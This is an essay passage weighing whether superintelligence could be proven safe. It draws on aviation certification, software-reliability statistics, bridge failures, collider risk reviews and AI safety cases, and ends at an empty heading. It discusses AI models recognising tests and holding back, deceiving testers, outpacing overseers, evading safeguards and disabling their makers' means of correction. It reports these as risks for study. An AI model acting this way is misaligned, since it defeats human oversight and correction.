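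The figure applies to each failure condition, not to the overall chance of a crash. Suppose that all aircraft of one type fly a total of 100 million hours before they retire. One failure condition at the limit would have about a 10% chance of ever occurring, but 100 such conditions would together cause about ten accidents. The FAA says that the values are not its goals or expectations for the accident rate. The values do not cover the main structure of the aircraft or engine parts that burst through their casing, which come under other rules. The agency also considers it infeasible to put numbers on crew error. Even for failures the values cover, meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

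### Why testing alone cannot show it

Suppose a system runs for T hours without failing. If its true failure rate is a constant λ per hour, the chance of such a clean run is e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T.

They can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/T. The same rule was used for the drug trial, where no deaths among 3,000 patients implied a risk below about 1 in 1,000. To show that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, they would need a T of about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to reach that total, and a single failure would lengthen the test by more than half.

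*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), by two NASA researchers, considers an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If a system only just met this target, testing one copy would take about 1.1 million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

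They then considered whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from their progress in removing bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If it kept improving at that pace, it would meet the target after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug would be rarer than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

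Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if they were. Programmers working apart can still make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. Butler and Finelli point out that a century of testing could easily miss joint failures that happen once in 10 million hours, so the testers might conclude that the system was over 300 times safer than it was.

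Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how much confidence a failure-free test justifies. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect only an even chance of another 1,000 hours without failure. A good record with earlier products also gives limited assurance. If a development method has met its target in n projects out of n, similar reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will do so again, so after ten successes the next project still has about an 8% chance of missing its target.

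Faster computers have since made it possible to simulate far more hours of use. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) welcome this but note that one can then doubt the simulation, and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also deny having set one numerical limit for all software, because a nuclear shutdown system with a few lines of code may allow much stronger evidence than an air traffic network.

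### What certifiers rely on instead

For hardware, certifiers rely largely on redundancy. Suppose an aircraft has two pumps, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. Testers can confirm that rate with about 300,000 hours of running without a failure, which 100 pumps would complete in a few months. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion.

The calculation is accurate only if the systems fail independently. In 1989 a fan disc in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died. Manufacturers therefore look for events that could disable several systems at once. For example, the FAA asks them to examine the aircraft zone by zone, checking which parts are next to each other.

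To show that a structure is safe, engineers rely on physics and on tests more severe than normal service. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upwards until they broke, at 154% of the greatest load expected in service. Regulators require wings to withstand 150%. An engineer who understands how metal bends can infer from this test that the wings will bear every smaller load of the same kind. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually lacks this continuity, so a program that copes with extreme demands can still fail on an ordinary-looking input.

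Software certifiers mainly examine how developers wrote and checked the software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the aviation software standard, which offers no guidance on predicting failure rates from the way developers worked because "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini had said that an earlier edition of the standard required a very low probability of failure but accepted other, insufficient evidence because nobody could prove the requirement was met. Some readers called this a caricature. Good working practices do make errors less likely, though nobody can say by how much.

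A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification would be stronger evidence. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. Engineers can also reduce how much depends on the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not let a plant's designers assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower probability of failure had to add separate protection.

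Butler and Finelli predicted that without a major change in design and verification methods, major disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". Airliners have instead become much safer since 1993, although they contain far more software. The industry evidently achieved more than it could have proved in advance. But people know this only because airlines have since flown an enormous number of hours, as Littlewood and Strigini said would be necessary.

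### What engineers learned from disasters

On 28 December 1879, part of the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed in a storm while a train was crossing it, killing about 75 people. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had made no special allowance for wind. A government inspector had approved the bridge the year before, after running heavy locomotives across it. He wrote that he wanted to watch a train cross in a high wind, but the railway opened the bridge without that test. The designers of the nearby Forth Bridge, which opened in 1890, allowed for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot.

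By 1940 every bridge designer allowed for wind, but mainly as a steady sideways push. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State could have withstood that kind of push from a much stronger wind, but a wind of about 40 miles per hour destroyed it four months after it opened. The wind made its slender deck twist back and forth, and the twisting grew until the deck tore apart. The engineers' calculations had been correct for the kind of failure they had in mind. Engineers now test models of long bridges in wind tunnels.

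The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, passed a misleading test. Its makers pressurised a section of the cabin about 18,000 times, many more than they expected in service, and it survived. In 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean after roughly 1,300 and 900 flights. Investigators repeatedly pressurised a whole fuselage in a water tank until it burst, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Cracks had grown from the corners of openings in the cabin. The makers' test section had lasted far longer than an ordinary cabin would because they had earlier subjected it to a very high pressure to check its strength, which hardened the metal at its weakest points.

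The burden of proof also mattered. Airlines stopped flying the Comet after the first of these crashes. They resumed flights ten weeks later, after engineers had made dozens of modifications but before anyone had found the cause. The second aircraft broke up 16 days later.

In *To Engineer Is Human* (1985), the engineer Henry Petroski draws on cases like these to describe a design as a hypothesis that a structure will stand. Engineers learn more from a failure, which refutes the hypothesis, than from a success, because a bridge may stand for years without meeting the conditions that would expose its flaw. Success can also be dangerous, because it tempts designers to make the next bridge longer and lighter. In the 1970s, the researchers Paul Sibly and Alistair Walker noticed that major bridge failures came about 30 years apart, roughly the time it takes for a new generation of engineers to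 stretch a familiar design too far. Their list had only five collapses, so the interval may be a coincidence, but the temptation they describe is real. Petroski's account allows for lessons without deaths, because engineers also learn from wings they break on purpose and from models in wind tunnels.

### How the burden of proof failed with the Boeing 737 MAX

The rules that grew out of these accidents did not prevent two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had the burden of proof and formally met it. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, so one faulty sensor could set it off by mistake.

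Boeing had classed such a mistake in normal flight as "major", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. This made the rest of the proof easy, because the rules allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and forbid single failures only if they would cause a catastrophe. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA specialists did not know. The agency had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees.

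On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots, whom Boeing had not told about the software, faced several alarms at once and lost control, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA then estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and within days regulators grounded the type worldwide. Boeing had needed evidence of safety before it could sell the aircraft, but after certification the aircraft kept flying until someone had enough evidence of danger.

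Congress tightened the law in 2020, and the FAA revised its circular partly to make manufacturers document failure modes and the time pilots take to respond to them. The same system has certified many very safe aircraft, so the case doesn't show that a burden of proof is useless. Boeing's calculations relied on a wrong assumption about people, and too few of the checkers were independent enough to challenge it.

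### Five conditions for engineering proof

Engineers can show that a bridge or an aircraft is safe, as far as they do, because five conditions mostly hold.

1. **A clear specification.** Engineers can say in advance what counts as failure. CEN defines the "limit states" beyond which a structure no longer meets its design criteria, and aircraft makers list failure conditions. Without such definitions, a test has no pass mark.
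2. **Understood physics.** Knowing why a part holds lets engineers predict how it will behave under loads they have not tried. It also tells them which tests would be the most severe.
3. **Representative tests.** A test has to reproduce the conditions that matter in use. Locomotives on a calm day could not reveal how the Tay Bridge would behave in a gale.
4. **An accident record.** Past failures reveal dangers that nobody thought to calculate, and they show whether the methods work. They also supplied the starting point for the one-in-a-billion rule.
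5. **Independent review.** Designers tend to overlook their own mistakes, and a company under commercial pressure has reasons not to look for them. Reviewers need access to the evidence, the expertise to understand it and the power to refuse approval.

Meeting one condition well can partly make up for meeting another poorly. Where manufacturers lack data on a new kind of system, the FAA lets them build in extra caution and then collect the missing data from aircraft in service. This works because the new system is usually one part of a familiar aircraft, and because the industry can survive being wrong about it. The comparison with bridges and aircraft applies more fully to superintelligence the more of these conditions its developers could meet.

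## Whether the engineering comparison fits superintelligence

Stuart Russell, who signed the 2025 Statement, is among the best-known advocates of the comparison with other industries. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate forum that developers should "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" before releasing them, as the makers of nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines must. He admitted that "safe" is too vague a requirement. At a minimum, he wanted developers to prove that a system would not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or revealing national security secrets. A system could meet this requirement and still be dangerous, but developers would have to learn a lot about predicting and controlling AI to meet it.

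Russell has also suggested numbers for acceptable risk. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Whitworth (2025) quotes him as reasoning that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Russell added that current AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a risk of about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. His figures vary, and a column in The New World gives his meltdown example as one in a million a year, which is ten times higher. They are best taken as illustrations. NDTV reports that at a 2026 summit in India he asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

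According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a public question session, Russell complains that AI companies oppose any limit on risk because they do not know how to comply with one. He compares them to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds instead of building aeroplanes. The birds keep eating the passengers, and when the regulator asks for evidence of safety, the breeders reply that they can't give any because they don't know how the birds work.

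People can easily overstate what other industries have to prove. According to the same summary, Russell said that aircraft engines must run for 80,000 hours without failure before certification. That would take more than nine years. The US rule requires an endurance test of 150 hours, and engineers learn most of what they know about an engine's safety in other ways.

The engineering comparison may mean that builders owe the public evidence of safety, or that ordinary engineering methods could supply it. Russell mainly makes the first claim. He told the Senate forum that AI used to resemble aeronautics, because researchers designed systems part by part, and that deep learning ended this. He now suspects that training a giant black box "isn't feasible because it doesn't support the kinds of safety guarantees" that people need, though he thinks superintelligence could be safe if developers built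 it differently. He therefore sees the poor fit between deep learning and engineering as a reason to stop using deep learning to build superintelligence.

### Achiam and Byrnes on specifications

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI is more confident that engineering methods would work. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that the safety practices of other engineering professions would be enough, and that people worried about extinction were making "one of the dumbest mistakes" clever people had ever made by rejecting those practices. A year later he complained that almost nobody in the field wanted to "write a damn specification", by which he meant hundreds of pages setting out how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable.

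The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) Byrnes had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe spacecraft. They knew exactly what a sensor had to measure, how often, how accurately and under what conditions. A bridge designer likewise knows how far the bridge may sway under a given load and wind.

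Byrnes then imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have given Bezos instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because he and his employees had not yet invented it. Such an AI would be valuable because it would do things its makers had not thought of, so they could not write a full specification for it.

One answer is that developers need only specify what the system must not do, much as aircraft makers list failure conditions. One commenter recommended the methods of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which designers start from the outcomes they want to prevent. Byrnes replies that a clever system would find loopholes in any list it followed only to the letter. He adds that if developers could make it follow the spirit of the list, the single line "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages.

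He is too dismissive of lists here, because inspectors can use them too. An inspector could check a system against the rule "Humans must always be able to shut the system down", but not against "Don't do bad things". Developers of superintelligence could therefore partly meet the condition of a clear specification, because the most important failure is loss of control, which people can describe reasonably well. However, developers cannot yet show that loss of control won't happen.

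Achiam also proposes something that AI companies already do. Another commenter on Byrnes's post points out that the companies write long specifications for chatbots, on topics such as medical advice and bioweapons, and that these specifications grow as the models become more capable. Byrnes doesn't think this will carry over to systems that act on their own for years. But he accepts Achiam's standard, and calls the engineers' practices "the bare minimum" for making something work the first time in a very new situation. He disagrees with Achiam about whether anyone knows how to apply them to AGI.

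### Distribution shift

A test is informative only if the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. Researchers call a difference between the two distribution shift. In Byrnes's example, engineers have driven a car only on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres per hour. The car may work 99.99% of the time there but fail at high speed in cold rain, and more indoor laps would not reveal this.

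Developers of superintelligence cannot avoid a shift between testing and deployment by designing better tests. They can safely test a system only where it has no chance of taking control, but they need to know what it would do if it had that chance. An AI system may also recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a bridge sways by the same amount whether or not an inspector is present. Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that testers have to assume the model is not deceiving them, which is part of what they want to find out.

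Engineers have managed comparable shifts before. Nobody could test the Parker probe's sensor inside the Sun's outer atmosphere, yet it worked there the first time. On such projects, engineers test equipment separately against heat, vacuum, radiation and vibration, and compare the measurements with detailed predictions. A wrong prediction reveals a gap in their understanding before launch. Once the predictions are consistently right, engineers have good reason to trust them in conditions they could not reproduce. Understanding why the system works is the condition on which superintelligence built by deep learning does worst, because researchers have no comparable theory of what a trained network will do.

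One commenter on Byrnes's post, who had worked on highly reliable computer systems, suggests redundancy. If 99.9% of the AI systems in a data centre were aligned, they could police the rest, much as institutions cope with unreliable people. But redundancy works only if failures are mostly independent, as the loss of all three hydraulic systems over Iowa showed. Copies of one network have the same flaws, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others.

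Independent review is the easiest of the five conditions to meet, since governments could create an inspectorate for AI as they did for aviation. Price notes that institutions with the authority to weigh the engineers' warning existed when NASA launched *Challenger*, but failed, and that nobody has yet built such institutions for AI. But an inspectorate could judge only the evidence that developers were able to produce.

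### A single irreversible trial

After a permanent loss of control, people could not correct their designs as engineers do after a crash. Yudkowsky calls this "irretrievability" in the title of a May 2026 essay, and compares it with the difficulty of repairing space probes. In 1982 NASA sent its Viking 1 lander on Mars new software to preserve the battery. The software overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might deliberately disable its makers' means of correcting it.

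Paul Christiano has argued that researchers can learn a lot about alignment before building superintelligence, from experiments and from failures that fall short of catastrophe. Yudkowsky agrees but doubts they would learn enough. NASA had decades of experience with spacecraft when it lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was a propellant leak past valves during the 11-month flight, which tests on Earth had not reproduced. But space hardware can also work on the first attempt, as the Parker sensor did. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats what happens before the first superhuman system as an open question. That seems right, since nobody knows how well lessons from weaker systems would carry over.

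Surviving one trial would not end the danger either. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against accepting that risk again for each new model, because at 2% per release, extinction would become more likely than not after 35 releases. Russell similarly compares superintelligence to an aeroplane that carries the whole world and never lands.

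### Objections from history and gradual progress

Critics can object that the comparison presupposes a mature science. Reliability engineering, which deals with the risk of equipment failure, became a core part of manufacturing only after the Second World War, according to MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025). Engineers developed it through long experience with existing machines. Developers of superintelligence would have to produce the results of such a science before they had any superintelligent machines to learn from. This difference in treatment weakens the claim that a halt would merely hold AI to the usual rules. But the objection also supports premise 3, because if the science is immature, nobody can now show that superintelligence is safe.

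Safety certification also came late in other industries. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but the US government began certifying aircraft only under a law of 1926. Russell himself has said that early domestic electricity caused frequent fires and electrocutions before insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories to certify equipment. Casar's complaint that no other industry sets its own risk tolerance would have been false of many industries in their first decades. This history weakens the case for a halt insofar as that case rests on precedent. Like the record of steam boilers, though, it is weak evidence about a technology whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

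A third objection is that AI may improve gradually enough for developers to correct each problem as it appears. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts no single "AGI moment", only "continuous improvement of a jagged frontier". If so, each system will differ only a little from the last, and the distribution shift at each step will be small. But the essay also predicts no "buffer" between the arrival of expert AI scientists and the wide use of AI agents where mistakes are costly. Developers might therefore go through many small steps with very little time to study each one.

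Byrnes thinks gradual progress would not help much. If people fear that a large bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he argues, it is no use testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one twice that size, and so on. This is true if the testers check only whether the atmosphere has caught fire. If they know which quantity governs ignition, they can measure it in the small tests and see how close it is to the danger point. Small steps are therefore useful when developers have a theory that identifies the warning signs. Because developers can form such theories by studying weaker systems, the possibility of gradual progress weakens the case for stopping AI at its present level. It does less to weaken the case for halting superintelligence alone, since weaker systems would still be available for study.

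*On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes a different engineering comparison from the physicist Michael Nielsen. Societies control fire by protecting everything around the match with fire-resistant materials, inspections and institutions, rather than by making matches safe. On this view, developers cannot show that superintelligence is safe by examining the system alone, because safety also depends on the world it enters. That may be right, but it makes the burden of proof heavier. Unlike a match, a hostile superintelligence would also search for gaps in the protections around it.

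### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

No bridge or aircraft could destroy the world, but physicists have twice seriously considered whether their own experiments might. On the Manhattan Project, they feared that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The fusion would release more heat, which might make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

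A 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller gave reasons to think that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy as radiation. They compared gains and losses at different temperatures and found that the losses were always greater. In a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they concluded that no self-propagating reaction was likely "whatever the temperature" of the air. They found it disquieting that the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than those then planned could have made enough air that hot.

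But in their closing sentence, they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". Häggström sees a parallel with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and also called for further research. OpenAI released GPT-4 anyway. The parallel is somewhat unfair to the physicists, who could explain why ignition would fail, whereas OpenAI had mainly observed that its model did badly on tests. The physicists' report also appeared a year after the first atomic test in July 1945, so it cannot show exactly how much doubt remained beforehand. James Conant, a senior official on the project who witnessed the test, was so surprised by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire, according to the Nuclear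 Secrecy Blog.

The project also had no agreed limit on the risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) discusses a published interview in which the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could find no such calculation. The 1946 report contains no probability, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Even if Bethe was right, Compton apparently thought a risk of this size to everyone on Earth was close to acceptable in a war against the Nazis.

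### The collider reviews

In 1999 some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine on Long Island that smashes heavy nuclei together, could create a "killer strangelet". This would be a lump of an unknown kind of matter that converted every nucleus it touched into more of the same, until it had consumed the Earth. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes two physicists who list the unlikely things that would all have to be true for this to happen: strangelets would have to exist, be reasonably stable, have a negative charge even though theory strongly favours a positive one, and be light enough for the collider to make.

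Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger, using theoretical arguments and the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. If such collisions readily made killer strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist and astronomers would see many more stars explode. From this, one group calculated that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million. The other gave upper limits from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on how pessimistic its assumptions were.

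Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected that these limits were much less reassuring than the reviewers had said. Multiplying 2 in 100 million by a world population of 6 billion gives 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 gives 60,000. The first group had also claimed that its result made the collider safe to run for 500 million years. But that period contains 50 million ten-year runs, so a limit of 2 in 100 million per run would allow a 63% chance of destroying the Earth at some point. The second group had said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, it withdrew this language and relied on its theoretical arguments instead. Kent did not claim that the collider was dangerous, and he stressed that these figures were limits on the risk, not estimates of it.

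Kent then asked what limit would be consistent with existing policy on radiation, which requires precautions against very small numbers of expected deaths. Even on lenient assumptions, and ignoring future generations, he arrived at about one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year. With 6 billion people alive, this amounts to about one expected death every 170,000 years. This limit is far stricter than the others proposed for a global catastrophe.

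| Person | Highest acceptable probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | 2% in total | Personal judgement about AI and other dangers |
| Compton, as reported | 3 in a million for the bomb tests | Wartime judgement |
| Price | About 1 in 10 million, as a crude upper bound | Serious accidents per commercial flight |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year | A stricter version of a limit for nuclear meltdowns |
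| Kent | About 1 in a quadrillion per year | Consistency with radiation policy |

These limits differ by a factor of more than a trillion, so supporters of a halt can't derive a single number from "the standard of other industries". Russell's limit is lenient compared with Kent's, and is only 10 to 100 times stricter than his own figure for a meltdown, although extinction would kill vastly more people.

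Kent's recommendations about procedure are easier to apply. He wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk before the experiment, and he wanted the reviewers to include experts with no stake in it. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he also called for a separate team to look for flaws in the case for safety. All three could be done for superintelligence.

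The examples of particle colliders and the atomic bomb give mixed support to a halt. In both cases the fears appear to have been groundless, and physicists went ahead largely on their own judgement. But they had reassurance from either a calculation based on well-tested physics or billions of years of similar natural collisions. Developers of superintelligence have neither, and many experts in the field think the danger is far from negligible.

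### The risk that a safety argument is wrong

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on collider safety spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The difficulty with such a number is that the physicist is much more likely than that to have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a formula that takes account of this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

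P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and this is the figure that a safety report gives. P(X|not A) is the chance if the argument is flawed. Suppose a report promises a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and in that case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶,

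or about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report promised. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They distinguish between mistakes in calculation, in the model and in the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its real age, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.

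The most worrying example is a modeling mistake. When the United States tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb in 1954, its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). They were some of the best physicists in the world, working on a well-funded project with obvious dangers, only eight years after the report on igniting the atmosphere.

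In 2005, Max Tegmark, now president of the Future of Life Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the collider reviews had treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence of safety than it is, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, but RHIC had by then been running for five years. One of the original arguments also had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to rule out.

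When a risk estimate is close to zero, the true risk can be much higher than the estimate but only slightly lower. The reverse is true of very high estimates. Someone who gives MIRI's argument a 30% chance of being sound, and puts the risk of extinction at 90% if it is and 1% if it isn't, should estimate the total risk at about 28%. One objection to the formula is that it would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply, much as critics of Pascal's wager do, that without a plausible mechanism for harm, refusing to drop the pencil seems just as dangerous as dropping it.

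Experts can reduce the risk of a mistake by finding several independent arguments. When critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole, physicists replied in a 2008 review that tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and then the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. If they neither evaporated nor stayed charged, either they would grow too slowly to matter or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A black hole would be dangerous only if all these arguments failed. In the earlier example, the total risk was about one in a million. A second independent argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed would reduce it to about two in a billion, if the risk with both flawed is still 1 in 1,000.

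The formula shows how difficult Russell's limit would be to meet. Suppose a flaw in a developer's safety argument for a superintelligence would mean a 10% chance of catastrophe in the first year. This is much higher than the figure for a collider, because there is a plausible mechanism for the disaster. To keep the total below one in 100 million, the chance of a flaw would have to be below one in 10 million. No single argument about a new technology deserves that much confidence. Three independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, would be enough, but nobody knows how to produce even one for a system whose workings they do not understand. A limit of 0.1%, calculated earlier for a loss a thousand times greater than the benefit, would allow a 1% chance of a flaw. That is still demanding, but a developer might one day meet it. A halt that ended only when someone met Russell's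 limit could easily become permanent.

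## Whether a deep learning system can be shown to be safe

Premise 3 is that nobody can now show that superintelligence built by deep learning would be safe. Bourgon (2023) made a version of this claim to the US Senate in *Written statement*, on behalf of MIRI, which he heads. He said that people have "no real understanding" of how grown systems work, and he wanted nobody to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agree that they "fully understand the relevant phenomena".

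Bourgon asks for more than premise 2 does. Doctors gave patients general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing much about how the drugs worked, because long experience had shown that the risk was small. Developers of superintelligence can't gain that kind of experience first, so they would need to understand their systems much better than doctors understood anaesthetics.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

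In several dangerous industries, operators show that a system is safe by writing a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In a safety case for a chatbot, for example, the developer might claim that it can't help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The evidence might be a trial in which amateurs with the chatbot did no better than amateurs with a search engine. The argument would explain why this evidence supports the claim, perhaps because the volunteers were as skilled and patient as likely attackers.

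Developers sometimes leave out the argument that links their evidence to their safety claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published outline in which the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rested directly on evidence. Without an argument, reviewers can't tell which assumptions to challenge.

They also object that AI developers mostly write safety cases after finishing the model. Engineers in other industries start the safety case at the design stage and keep revising it until they retire the system. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". AI developers can make some decisions of this kind, such as removing material about weapons from the training data. But they do not design the mechanism that training produces, so they have fewer such decisions to cite than an aircraft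 maker.

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) writes that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its surroundings and stating the conditions in which people will use it. They usually consider intended use rather than deliberate attack. These steps are hard to apply to superintelligence, because a system that can do almost any task has almost no stated conditions of use, and if its goals are wrong, the system itself may be the attacker.

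OpenAI accepts that its safety cases are immature. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. So one of the companies building the most advanced systems accepts premise 3 in substance, at least for now.

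### Inability, control and trustworthiness

A safety case for an AI model usually rests on one of three grounds.

| Ground | What the developer claims | What weakens it as ability grows |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the harm, however people used it | The model gains the ability |
| Control | The model could cause the harm, but safeguards would stop it | The model becomes better at evading safeguards than the people who test them |
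| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but reliably would not | Tests of its goals become harder to interpret |

Developers can make an inability argument for many of today's chatbots, but by definition not for superintelligence. A control argument can work for somewhat more capable systems. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), it also has to show that nobody will steal the model or modify it to remove its restrictions. Developers test safeguards by asking a team of people to attack them as a hostile AI would, and then argue that the real AI could do no better. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that this claim is hard to justify once the system is about as capable as human experts. The team's failure to break the safeguards is weak evidence that a more capable AI would fail too.

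*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists "defeaters" for one such safety case, which are reasons an argument might fail even if its evidence is accurate. One that remains unresolved is that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond. It may also use strategies no human would think of, so comparing it with human attackers may understate the danger, and it may recognise a test and hold back. These last two defeaters mainly undermine inability arguments, so the safety case relies more heavily on control. That is sensible for current models, but control arguments also fail for superintelligence.

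That leaves trustworthiness, which requires evidence about the system's goals. Westover (2026) writes in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, "even in theory". He favours slowing AI down, but optimists would struggle to name a counterexample to this claim. By 2026 developers had three main kinds of evidence about goals: behavioural tests, readings of a network's internals, and their own overall assessments of each model.

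### What a hacking exercise revealed

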